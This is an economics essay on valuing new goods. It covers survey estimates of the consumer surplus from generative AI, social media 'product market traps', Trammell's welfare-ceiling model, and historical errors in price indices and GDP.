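Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They surveyed American adults who had used generative AI at least once, and kept 1,491 responses from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. The main question was whether the person would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

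A single yes or no says little about one person's valuation, but almost 2,000 answers trace out a demand curve. The researchers fitted a logit curve, in which the probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α sets how readily users accept in general, and β sets how fast acceptance rises with the offer. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each offer. The researchers measured this area only from $0 to $500 because nobody answered a question about a larger amount. They then multiplied the mean by 12 months and by the number of users, which they calculated from a separate survey of AI adoption and the size of the US population aged 18 to 64.

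| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27. With either figure, the median more than tripled, while the mean rose by 27 percent. Yearly surplus rose by $56 billion. Of this, $31 billion came from higher valuations with the number of users held fixed, and a little over $19 billion came from new users counted at the old valuation. The remaining $5 billion or so came from the higher valuation applying to the new users too.

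The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks these estimates, puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the entire increase in surplus came from growth in the number of users, which must have exceeded 6 percent in four months. Newer users may value AI less than early adopters do, or the fall in valuations may only be sampling error.

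Consumers pay little compared with this surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together took in $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, less than a tenth of the surplus in the United States alone.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

In March 2026 the average user would have wanted $124.50 for a month without AI, yet half of users would have settled for $11.48 or less. Slides by Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, show how such a gap arises. They give the share of users who refused each offer in a survey that also produced a mean of $98:

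| Offer for one month without AI | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

About 44 percent of users would have given up every AI tool for a dollar, while more than a quarter turned down $150. If we join these points with straight lines, the area under them, which estimates the mean valuation, is $98, and half of it lies between $150 and $400. The mean therefore depends mostly on a minority of enthusiasts, who are probably the people who use AI most. In the March 2026 data, regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', and people who used AI for work or technical help also valued it more.

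Collis dates this survey to the end of 2024, but the paper dates its $98 figure to July 2025. If both refer to the same data, the 27 percent rise may have taken fifteen months instead of eight.

Total surplus is the mean surplus per user times the number of users, so calculating it requires the mean. For Facebook, however, the researchers used the median to keep extreme answers from dominating the result. Using the median for AI in March 2026 would give about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. Comparing the $172 billion with Facebook's $102 billion therefore compares an estimate based on the mean with one based on the median.

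The mean also depends on the cap the researchers place on valuations. About 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. A logit curve with β of about 0.41 reproduces both the mean and the median that the paper reports for March 2026. When β is 1 or less, refusals decline so slowly as offers rise that the area under the curve, and therefore the mean, would be infinite without a cap. On the fitted curve, a cap of $250 would give a mean of about $76 and a yearly surplus of $105 billion, while a cap of $1,000 would give a mean of about $200 and a yearly surplus of $280 billion.

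Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because it counts nothing above $500 for anyone, which is right if the refusals are sincere. But a few careless answers can matter a lot at this end of the curve, which is why the Facebook study left out its $1,000 offer when fitting a straight line. The data cannot show which refusals were sincere, because each person answered only one question about money.

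### Other ways the answers can mislead

Unlike the Facebook participants, nobody in the AI survey lost access to a chatbot or received a payment. People may answer differently when nothing is at stake, which economists call hypothetical bias. According to Collis, valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the choices were real. If AI users behave the same way, $172 billion is much too low, but nobody knows whether the ratio holds for chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the bias should be similar in each survey, which would make the changes over time more reliable than the levels.

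Related surveys have produced very different medians. Brynjolfsson presented preliminary results in May 2025 that put the median value of ChatGPT alone at $25 a month. Losing ChatGPT should matter less than losing every AI tool, since its users could switch to Gemini or Claude. Yet the median for all AI tools was $3.39 in July 2025, and only $0.52 in a sample of 502 people in December 2024. The surveys differ in their samples and their other questions, but results this far apart still suggest that the median could be several times too high or too low.

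People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. For the buyer in the earlier example, both amounts are $45 because her demand does not depend on her income. In practice, the gap is often large. Part of it is reasonable, because a person's means limit what she can pay but not what she can ask for. Part of it may be reluctance to part with things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use willingness to accept because their respondents already have AI. For a good that has not arrived yet, willingness to pay would be just as natural a measure, and would probably give a lower value.

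A high WTA can also come from habit. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) cites an estimate by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that digital addiction causes about a third of social media use. Someone who wishes she used an app less may still demand a lot of money to stop tomorrow, in which case her answer overstates how much the app benefits her.

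People's answers about AI may partly reflect the extra money they earn with it. Almost half of the March 2026 respondents used it at work. A freelancer who earns $200 more a month with AI would want at least that much to give it up, but GDP already includes her extra earnings. Adding the full $172 billion to GDP would count any such earnings twice.

A month is also a short time, and a year of access may not be worth twelve times as much. In hypothetical choices, people valued a year of Facebook at about ten times as much as a month. If the same held for AI, the March 2026 surplus would be $144 billion instead of $172 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that a year of AI could be worth more than twelve times a month. The ratio could plausibly be higher than twelve because a student can put off some work for a month but not for a year, or lower because a person who loses a tool for good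 has time to find another way of doing things. Nobody has yet run the longer experiment with AI.

Adding the values of several goods can also give the wrong total. Brynjolfsson and his team put the total surplus from 24 categories of digital goods at $900 a month, around 18 percent of average monthly income in the United States. They allowed for substitution within each category, for example between Google Maps and Apple Maps, but not between categories, such as social media and news. Suppose a reader gets her news equally well from social media and from news sites. She would ask for little to give up either one, because she could still use the other, but a lot to give up both. The sum of her two separate answers is therefore too low. For goods that people use together, the sum is too high. Smartphones and mobile internet are each much less useful without the other, so a person's answer for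 either one includes much of the value of the pair. The question about AI asks people to give up all AI tools at once, which avoids the error from adding up substitutes.

### Products that users wish did not exist

These surveys ask what one person would accept to give up a good while everyone else keeps it. If most of a student's friends use TikTok, she may want a lot of money to quit, even if she would be happier had TikTok never existed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between the value people place on their own access and the value they place on the product existing at all.

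Write u(1, X) for a person's well-being if she uses a free product that a share X of other people use, and u(0, X) for her well-being if she does not. The scale is in dollars and starts from zero in a world where nobody uses the product. The usual measure of her surplus is

u(1, X) − u(0, X)

which compares using the product with being left out. The value to her of the product's existence is just u(1, X), because the alternative is zero. The two are equal only if being left out costs her nothing. When u(0, X) is negative, she can have a positive surplus from a product that makes her worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

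An experiment in 2023 tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate in return for money. Last, they valued a deactivation that covered every participating student, including themselves. They could ask to be paid for this or pay to make it happen.

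| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok gave its average user a surplus of $55, but its existence on campus made her $24 worse off. The formula implies that being the only one without TikTok would have cost her $79. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-users wanted the platforms gone even more than users did. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

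Dislike of technology companies might explain such answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students put a large positive value on the existence of these apps, and only 5 percent said they would rather live in a world without them. Some students may also have doubted that a campus-wide deactivation would happen. On average, they put the chance of the Instagram deactivation at 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely valued Instagram's existence even lower.

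The shares are less certain than the overall pattern. When asked without money at stake, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform, which reverses the order of the two. Students are also unusual users, and the deactivation covered one campus for four weeks. Still, the gap between $55 and minus $24 is large enough to put other estimates for social media in doubt. The Facebook estimate of $42.17 a month comes from asking people about quitting alone. If Facebook works like TikTok, GDP-B may be counting a loss as a benefit.

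Nobody has run this experiment for AI tools. A person who uses a chatbot to plan meals loses little if her neighbors use one for that too, much as with maps. But a student who uses one to keep up with classmates might want a lot of money to be the only one who stops, and very little if the whole class stopped too.

### Goods that nobody has used

Brynjolfsson and colleagues screened out people who had never used generative AI, because they had nothing to give up. Even users may need time to find out what a new product can do for them. The median value of AI tools was $0.52 a month in December 2024 and $11.48 in March 2026. The tools improved over that period, but people also had more time to learn what to use them for.

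*LLM Time Machines*, a 2025 working paper by Collis, Eggers and Brynjolfsson, explores valuing goods in years when nobody ran a survey by having a language model answer in place of people from those years. Asking today's users about the past does not work well, because their current opinion of a product affects their answers. In a test described by Brynjolfsson, GPT-4 Turbo answered as Americans with the same demographics as 12,000 people surveyed about Facebook between 2016 and 2024, and its median valuations did not differ significantly from theirs.

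A language model can imitate Facebook users because it was trained on a lot of text by people who know Facebook. It has no such text about a good that does not exist yet. A survey could ask people what they would pay for such a good, such as a cure for a known disease, but only if someone has already thought of it. In 1836, for example, Rothschild could have said what he would pay for a cure for his infection.

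## The argument that no amount of old goods replaces a new one

Economists use demand curves and surveys to put a money value on a new good, but for some goods there may be no sum that would make up for going without them. Trammell argues this with an imaginary version of the Golden Horde, a successor state of Genghis Khan's empire, in which people consume nothing but horses.

The first horse is very useful, the tenth is less useful, and the ten-thousandth adds almost nothing. Economists in the Horde would probably find that more horses always make people better off, but by less and less, and that well-being approaches but never passes a "welfare ceiling", the highest level that unlimited quantities of a fixed set of goods can give. Trammell thinks a middle-class life in a rich country today is above the Horde's ceiling. If he is right, no number of horses is worth as much as a modern person's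 consumption, and it makes no sense to call that consumption "more than infinite" or to say that the Horde consumed nothing.

### When no income is enough

Economists who compare living standards across centuries often notice that a modern basket of goods is far better than the official figures imply. If measured consumption per person were 50 times what it was in some earlier century, most people would still much rather have today's basket than 50 of the old ones. Economists usually then make what Trammell calls the common mistake, concluding that statisticians have overestimated inflation and that a better index would show how many old florins match a modern salary.

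As an example, he quotes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for goods that do something no earlier good did. Nordhaus would look for the "reservation income", the income people would need without the new good to be as well off as they are with it on their actual income. For the buyer in the earlier example, with her $1,000 income and $45 surplus, it is $1,045. But a member of the Horde who has a smartphone and some horses may be better off than any number of horses alone could make him. In that case, he has no reservation income.

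The economist Donald Boudreaux came close to this conclusion in 2016. As HumanProgress recounts in *How much money would it take for you to agree to live out your life a century ago?*, he would not have swapped his life for one in 1916 even with an extra billion dollars. He inferred that he was more than a billionaire by 1916 standards, which is correct as a lower bound. But if he would also have refused every larger sum, his 2016 income had no equivalent in 1916 dollars, and no inflation rate could convert it.

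### A model with a product range

Trammell's model describes consumption with two numbers instead of one. The first is the product range, L, which is the number of available goods different enough from one another that more of one does not replace another. The second is total spending, C. Every good costs $1 a unit, and c units of a good give the utility

v(c) = (1 − c^(1−n)) / (n − 1)

where n is the curvature, which sets how fast additional units lose their value. If n is above 1, the term c^(1−n) shrinks toward zero as c grows, so v approaches 1/(n − 1) and never exceeds it. For less than one unit the formula would give a negative number, and the model uses zero instead. Otherwise, the invention of a good would harm everyone who didn't buy it.

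Since all goods are equally useful and cost the same, a buyer who can afford a reasonable amount of each spends C/L on every one. Her total utility is

U = L × (1 − (C/L)^(1−n)) / (n − 1)

and her welfare ceiling is L/(n − 1). More spending brings her closer to the ceiling, while new goods raise it. With n = 2 the formula simplifies to U = L − L²/C, which gives these results:

| Goods available | Spending | Utility | Ceiling | Spending on the first ten goods that gives the same utility |
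|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | 9.00 | 10 | $100 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 9.999 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 11 | $100 | 9.79 | 11 | $476 |
| 12 | $100 | 10.56 | 12 | none |

A thousandfold increase in spending on the ten old goods adds almost 1 to her utility, while two new goods add 1.56 with no increase in spending. If only one new good arrives, Nordhaus's reservation income is $476. If two arrive, her utility is above the old ceiling, so no reservation income exists. Richer people need fewer new goods to pass the old ceiling, and someone who spends $1,000 needs only one.

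Some kinds of price index can still take account of the new goods. With twelve goods for sale, the buyer needs only $48 to reach her old utility of 9, so the cost of her old standard of living has fallen by 52 percent. A statistician could divide her $100 by this lower cost and report a real income of $208. But spending $208 on the ten old goods would give her a utility of only 9.52, compared with the 10.56 she has now. The index correctly measures the fall in the cost of her old standard of living, but it can't measure how much better off she is. In a survey, she would say that she'd pay at most $52 for access to the two new goods, but that no payment would persuade her to give them up.

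In this model, well-being can rise without limit only if spending and the product range both keep growing. If her spending stays at $100, additional goods stop helping once there are 50 of them and her utility is 25, because she would have to spread her money too thinly.

Most growth models assume there is no such ceiling. Since a 1990 paper by Paul Romer, economists have usually modelled new products with the CES preferences that Feenstra used and an elasticity of substitution above 1. If the elasticity is 2, utility is calculated by taking the square root of the quantity of each good, adding the roots and squaring the total. Spending $100 on twelve equally priced goods is then as good as spending $120 on ten, and enough of the old goods can always make up for a missing one.

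In Trammell's model the elasticity is 1/n, or one half when n is 2. Feenstra's formula fails at elasticities this low, but Trammell's model still works because the buyer in it can live without a good but is worse off.

### What interest rates might reveal

If the model is roughly right, interest rates contain information about how fast the product range grows. In the model, the value of an extra dollar is (C/L)^(−n), which depends only on spending per good. If spending grows at the rate gC and the product range at gL, spending per good grows at gC − gL, and an extra dollar loses value at n times that rate. People will save only if interest makes up for this loss and for their impatience, d. The interest rate must therefore be

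r = d + n(gC − gL)

With round numbers of 3 percent for the interest rate, 1 percent for impatience, 2 percent for spending growth and 2 for curvature, the equation becomes 3 = 1 + 2 × (2 − gL). The growth rate of the product range, gL, is then 1 percent a year, and at that rate the welfare ceiling doubles in about 70 years.

An economist who ignored new goods would leave out gL and infer a curvature of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Utility with a curvature of 1 is logarithmic and has no upper bound, so she would wrongly conclude that more of the old goods could make people better off without limit.

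A similar gap between the two curvatures appears in financial data. Investors hold bonds even though stocks earn much more on average, which suggests that they dislike risk and that n is high. But people also save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, which suggests that n is low. The standard model uses the same n for both choices. Both can make sense if new goods arrive over time. If your income tripled tomorrow, you might soon run out of worthwhile things to buy, but if it tripled over several decades, you would have new things to spend it on.

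Trammell points out that this would also reconcile two views about policy: that money does much more good for the poor than for the rich today, and that it is worth paying a lot to prevent climate damage to descendants who will be richer than we are. The first view requires strong curvature, which in the standard model makes losses to rich descendants look unimportant.

*New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon, 2019) adds a similar mechanism to a standard model of financial markets. In the model, growth in the number of product groups makes future consumption more valuable, so people save more and the risk-free interest rate falls.

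Other explanations fit the same data. Some economists use Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate people's attitudes toward risk from their attitudes toward timing. Others suppose that people develop expensive habits or want to keep up with neighbors who are also getting richer. In either case, a future dollar stays valuable even if nobody invents anything. Trammell lists these explanations and does not claim that new goods are probably the main cause.

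The more these other causes explain, the less growth in the product range the data imply. If habits had the same effect as half a percentage point of that growth, the estimate above would drop from 1 percent a year to 0.5. The estimate also depends on the interest rate. A rate of 2 percent would imply that the product range grows by 1.5 percent a year, and a rate of 5 percent would imply no growth. The calculation shows how one could measure the product range, but the 1 percent figure is only an illustration.

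### Food and string quartets

A welfare ceiling for each good also makes real GDP misleading, even when statisticians record every price and quantity correctly. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, imagine an economy that at first produces only food and gets 5 percent better at it every year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Productivity in quartet performance grows by only 1 percent a year, an example of Baumol's cost disease, in which some services get more expensive relative to goods because the work is hard to speed up.

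In Trammell's simpler version, the quantity of food grows by 5 percent a year whether or not there are quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year once it is no longer tiny. People are better off with the quartets because they have just as much food and also some music. The number of performances also starts near zero, so the statistics omit no large surplus when quartets are introduced.

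As food becomes abundant, each additional meal is worth less. Food's share of spending shrinks, so food counts for less in real GDP growth. Once music takes half of all spending, real GDP grows by 3 percent a year. When music's share reaches four fifths, growth is 1.8 percent, and over time it falls toward 1 percent. Without the quartets, growth would have stayed at 5 percent. A century of 5 percent growth multiplies real GDP by about 130, while a century of 1 percent growth multiplies it by less than 3. In the long run, real GDP is therefore far lower because of an invention that made everyone better off.

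How fast growth slows depends on what people want. *Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and its Consequences* (2015) compares two imaginary islands that differ only in their preferences. One sector makes up 98 percent of each economy at the start, and its productivity grows by 5 percent a year throughout. After 98 years, GDP is growing by 2.5 percent a year on one island and 0.9 percent on the other.

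John Wentworth's *What do GDP growth curves really mean* describes the same effect in real statistics. Goods that become far cheaper end up with almost no weight, so real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has not transformed. For example, anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but this adds almost nothing to GDP because readers spend their money on new books.

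Trammell extends the example to a long list of possible inventions, each slower-growing than the last: food at 5 percent a year, quartets at 5/2 percent, haircuts at 5/3 percent and so on. In a society that invents the first n of them, real GDP eventually grows at 5/n percent a year. Each further invention makes people better off but lowers that growth rate.

Even in such a world, GDP would look like a good measure of prosperity. Countries with a higher GDP could afford more of whatever goods existed at the time, and later centuries would be both richer and better to live in than earlier ones. Economists find that GDP correlates with prosperity across countries and over time, but we can't conclude from this that the better of two possible futures is the one with faster GDP growth.

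Trammell gives two reasons to expect new goods to slow growth. Researchers who work on more goods have less time for each, and producers may find it harder to expand output of a good that has barely left the prototype stage. But new goods don't always slow growth. Semiconductors, for example, have grown much faster than most older goods.

By contrast, Horii (2025) presents a growth model in which long-run GDP growth closely follows growth in money-metric utility, meaning the spending that would make a person equally well off at fixed prices. Whether new goods make GDP misleading therefore depends on which goods arrive, how fast their output grows and how quickly people tire of the old ones.

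### Why the order of events matters

Now suppose that the quartets disappear again. Music output falls to zero, which can only lower real GDP further. People are left with only food, and exactly as much of it as if nobody had ever invented the quartet, yet measured real GDP is lower than it would have been in that case. Two economies that produce identical things can therefore have different real GDPs because of their histories.

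This can happen even if no good appears or disappears. Suppose that everyone's utility is log f + q, where f is the quantity of food and q the number of concerts. People then divide their spending between food and concerts in the ratio 1 to q. At one concert they spend half their money on food, and at three concerts a quarter. Let food double and concerts rise from one to three, with a statistical office that updates its weights continuously:

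| Order of events | Real GDP after the first change | Real GDP after both |
|---|---|---|
| Food doubles, then concerts triple | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Concerts triple, then food doubles | 2.00 | 2.38 |

Real GDP starts at 1 in both cases, and people finish with the same food, concerts and utility. In the first case, food doubles while it still takes half of spending, so its growth gets more weight in real GDP. There is no welfare ceiling in this example. Real GDP depends on the order of events because preferences are not homothetic, meaning that richer people split their budgets differently. Specialists in index numbers have known about this problem since at least the 1970s, but Trammell thinks too many other economists have forgotten it.

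A statistical office could avoid the problem by valuing everything at the prices of one fixed year, but this can give absurd results. In Trammell's example, someone turns the oceans into orange juice. GDP at last year's juice prices would rise enormously, but the main change for most people would be free juice at the beach. He and Jones prefer to infer changes in welfare from what people pay to avoid death.

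### Does the ceiling exist?

The reservation income can fail to exist even without Trammell's formula, if someone prefers a particular life with the new goods to any quantity of the old ones. Trammell did choose a utility function that has a ceiling, but choosing a CES function with an elasticity above 1 rules the ceiling out just as arbitrarily. Consumer theory has no general rule that a person who can buy only some goods can still reach every level of well-being.

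How far the ceiling rises depends on the formula. It makes every good equally useful, so the hundredth invention raises the ceiling as much as the first. If each new good were worth half as much as the one before, the ceiling could never reach twice what the first good provides.

Many new products also do much the same job as old ones. Trammell accepts this, and he would not count a bigger loaf of bread or, presumably, a third kind of Cheerios as an addition to the product range. Goods like the car, which met an old want for transport, are harder cases. Even there, the old goods may have a ceiling on how well they can meet the want, since no number of horses will carry a person across a continent in a day.

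The very rich offer some evidence about the ceiling on welfare from today's goods. Trammell and Jones suggest that people like Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos may get almost nothing from spending more on existing goods, though they still gain from new ones such as the smartphone. This is a guess about how billionaires feel. Many of them do keep trying to get richer, perhaps because they want influence or plan to give the money away.

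They may also enjoy being richer than other people, and so might a man with a million horses. Trammell answers that the comparison should leave out rank. He supposes that everyone in the Horde gets a million times as many horses, so a middle-class member stays middle-class. His intuition is that a middle-class person today is still better off than that member.

Some people have turned down high rank in a similar choice. The economist Tim Taylor asks his students whether they would rather have $70,000 a year today or $70,000 a year in 1900, when it was worth about $700,000 in today's money and came with a mansion and servants. According to NPR's *Would You Rather Be Rich In 1900, Or Middle-Class Now?* (2010), about two thirds choose today. Time reported a similar share in NPR's online poll before voting had ended. For these people, modern goods outweigh both a high rank and ten times the official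 real income. But a student who refuses $70,000 in 1900 might accept $7 million, so the question doesn't show whether any amount of old goods would be enough.

People may also get used to new goods. According to *Those were the days* (2011), Gallup asked Americans in March 1939 whether they would rather have lived in the horse-and-buggy days. 25 percent said yes and 70 percent said no, yet 63 percent thought Americans had been happier and more contented back then. These answers are weak evidence about how happy people were, especially after a decade of depression. But we would expect them if people who had never owned a car didn't miss it, while those who had one would hate to lose it. Trammell's argument is much stronger if being better off means having the life one prefers than if it means being more contented.

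## How much official statistics have missed

If Trammell is right, only part of the gain from new goods has an equivalent in money. Economists have long disagreed about how much of that part official statistics miss. Some estimates imply that living standards grew several times more over two centuries than the official figures show. Others imply an error of a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

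### The price of light

The best-known evidence for a large error is a history of artificial light by William Nordhaus, the economist who proposed the "reservation income". A conventional price index tracks the prices of things people buy to make light, such as candles, gas or electricity, and links in each new one when it arrives. Nordhaus instead tracked the price of light itself, per lumen-hour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it produces about 13 lumen-hours in an hour.

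He tested the oldest technologies himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood in an open fire, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and recorded the brightness of each with a light meter. The wood lasted three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a better light. He could then compare how much light people at different dates could get for the same amount of work:

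| Source of light | What 60 hours of work provides, as time with one modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles | about 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, early 1990s | 52 years |

Measured in hours of work, light became about 500,000 times cheaper between the first row and the last. Bresnahan and Gordon report that its dollar price has fallen to one three-hundredth of its 1800 level. Nordhaus calculated that the price fell 3.6 percent a year relative to an index based on the price of fuel, which compounds to a factor of roughly a thousand over 192 years.

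Nordhaus's method needs no reservation price. Gas lamps and electric bulbs both produce lumens, so he could compare them directly and count the gain from the switch. The method would not work for the first antibiotic, which had no such predecessor.

Even a large error in the price of light has little effect on the overall price index. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes a calculation by Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories that the world has spent about 0.72 percent of its GDP on light for 300 years. At that share, an error of 3.6 percentage points a year in the price of light adds less than 0.03 points a year to overall inflation, or about 5 percent over the whole period. The error would matter to the overall index only if other goods had similar errors.

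Nordhaus therefore sorted all consumption into three groups by how much technology had changed it. The least changed group included food eaten at home, and the most changed included transport, home entertainment and medical care. He then assumed a rate of error for each group. In official data, real wages rose by a factor of 13 between 1800 and 1992. Correcting for an average error of about 0.5 percentage points a year raises that factor to 40, and correcting for 1.4 points raises it to 190. The two higher estimates depend far more on his assumptions about the three groups than on his measurements of light.

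### Ancestors too poor to eat

Charles Hulten, who discussed Nordhaus's paper when it first appeared, calculated what the totals imply about incomes in 1800. Average disposable income in the United States was about $17,200 in 1991. Dividing by 13 gives $1,300 for 1800, in 1991 dollars. Correcting for the error lowers that figure to $430 using Nordhaus's low estimate and $90 using his high one.

Gordon (2021), in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*, calculated that at the high rate of error, a typical American household in 1800 would have had 39 cents a day at 1992 prices, enough for 1.3 pounds of potatoes and nothing else. He then extended the calculation back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died, assuming that official real wages did not grow between then and 1800. A household in 1569 could then have afforded 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day. Yet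 the people in Bruegel's paintings often look overfed and well clothed, with solid houses behind them.

So the high rate cannot have applied to every century and every kind of spending. But it could still be roughly right for someone with a 1992 income, who spends much of it on things like travel and medicine, which technology has transformed. A person with $90 a year would spend it all on food, which technology has changed much less. When the mix of spending depends on income in this way (preferences are not homothetic), the cost of a poor person's standard of living can change at a very different rate from the cost of a rich person's. Hulten's calculation applies the rich person's rate to the poor person.

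Gordon suspected that official indexes had also understated inflation in some necessities. If so, past incomes bought more than the official figures suggest. Between 1914 and 1993, the official index for clothing rose by a factor of 7.6, while the price of the median dress in the Sears catalogue rose by a factor of 32.7. Gordon compared prices and features in about 6,500 observations and found almost no improvement in quality to explain the difference. The official figures may have understated rent increases too. The Boskin Commission (1996), a panel that examined the US consumer price index for the Senate, noted that average rents paid by working-class families roughly quadrupled from 1950 to 1973, while the official rent index did not quite double. Better apartments explain part of that gap, but the commission could not tell how much.

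A new study of the same catalogues suggests the opposite. Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink of MIT used language models to extract product details from 5.1 million Sears listings, then estimated what buyers paid for each feature. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026), real consumption of goods grew by a factor of 39 between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3 in the standard figures. By this estimate, the standard figures missed about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, with the largest gap before the Second World War.

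The two studies seem to disagree about dresses. Gordon thought dresses from 1914 were, if anything, better made than those from 1993, with more silk and more ruffles. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes the MIT researchers' example of what $5.98 bought: a plaid gingham dress in 1922, a silk and wool one with embroidered sleeves in 1925, and an ornate all-silk one in 1928. Both accounts could be true if dresses improved in the 1920s and became plainer later. The MIT index also covers consumer goods generally, so it can show a large error even if Gordon is right about clothes.

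The official US price index did not include cars until 1935, which is a good reason to expect large errors in it before World War II. Bresnahan and Gordon describe a study by Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg, who found that car prices, adjusted for quality and general inflation, fell by about 5 percent a year from 1906 to 1940.

### A percentage point a year

The Boskin Commission, led by the Stanford economist Michael Boskin, estimated that the US consumer price index would overstate the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. The government raised pensions and tax brackets in line with the index, so overstating inflation would add to the national debt. The commission cited an estimate of $691 billion over ten years.

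About half of the 1.1 points came from new products and improvements in existing ones, according to the Sun Journal. Other errors arose because the index was slow to reflect people switching to cheaper goods and shops. Some new products took years to enter the index. Americans were buying room air conditioners in large numbers by 1951, but the index left them out until 1964. In 1996, when the country had more than 40 million mobile phone subscribers, the index still did not include mobile phones.

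The commission examined the index category by category, and its evidence was stronger for some categories than others. For appliances and televisions, it could use Gordon's earlier comparisons of individual models from 1947 to 1983. It estimated an error of 3 percent a year for appliances, 4 percent for televisions, radios and video recorders, and 15 percent for personal computers. These goods added only about 0.1 percentage points to the total error because together they were a small share of spending.

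For food there was almost no evidence apart from Hausman's cereal study. The commission asked how much a shopper would pay to choose from a modern supermarket instead of one from 30 years earlier. It guessed 20 percent for fresh produce, which now came in much greater variety in winter, and 10 percent for most other food eaten at home, or about 0.3 percent a year. Later data give a figure similar to that annual rate. *Using Machine Learning to Construct Hedonic Price Indices* (Cafarella, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that adjusting for quality lowered total food inflation between 2007 and 2015 from 5.9 percent to 2.8 percent, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 points a year.

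Not everyone agreed that the index was too high. The BLS already made large adjustments for quality, and The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought these adjustments overstated improvements by at least as much as the commission thought the index understated them.

Philippe Aghion and his co-authors have since identified another source of missing growth. When a product disappears from the shops and its successor is too different to compare, a statistical office often assumes that the price changed at the same rate as the prices of products still on sale. But products often disappear because a new one offers buyers better value, so the prices of the remaining products are a poor guide to the missing price change. Suppose an index covers ten equally weighted products. Nine of them become 2 percent more expensive, and the tenth disappears because a rival has launched something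 that serves buyers equally well for 20 percent less. True inflation is (9 × 2 − 20) / 10 = −0.2 percent, but the office records 2 percent.

Aghion and his co-authors estimate the total from the market share that surviving products lose to new ones, much as Feenstra's formula does. Reinsdorf and Schreyer (2017), in *Measuring Consumer Inflation in a Digital Economy*, accept that the problem exists but urge great caution about its measured size. The estimate needs strong assumptions, both to track the market share of surviving products and to convert a loss of share into a change in the cost of living.

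Greenwood and Uysal (2005), in *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, tried to measure the whole gain from new goods. In their model, people buy more kinds of goods as they get richer, not just more of each. They concluded that economic welfare in the United States grew by at least 1.5 percent a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps as much as 10 percent, depending on the measure. Welfare in 2000 would be about 20 times its 1800 level at the lower rate and about 190 million times at the higher rate. We can learn little from a range this wide about how much better off people became. Such a range is what we might expect if no sum of money in 1800 could have bought the life people had in 2000.

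### The case for a small error

Marshall Reinsdorf works on statistics at the International Monetary Fund and Paul Schreyer at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They responded to claims that official statistics had not kept up with digital technology. For each kind of product, they assumed the worst plausible error in its price index and multiplied it by the product's share of household spending in OECD countries.

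Accounting for digital products that replace older ones, as music streaming replaced CDs, could lower measured inflation by at most 0.1 percentage points a year. Accounting for a better choice of varieties could lower it by another 0.06 points, and adjusting fully for the quality of digital products by about 0.3. Together, these changes could lower measured inflation by slightly more than 0.4 points. Household consumption is about 70 percent of US GDP, so measured real GDP growth would rise by around 0.3 points.

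Errors for individual products can still be very large within these limits. Reinsdorf and Schreyer cite an estimate that prices of information and communication equipment fell by 9.9 percent a year between 2004 and 2014, 5.8 percentage points faster than the official US index showed. They also point out that some errors are in the opposite direction. Customers who scan their own groceries do work that a cashier used to do, and no index counts this as a decline in service.

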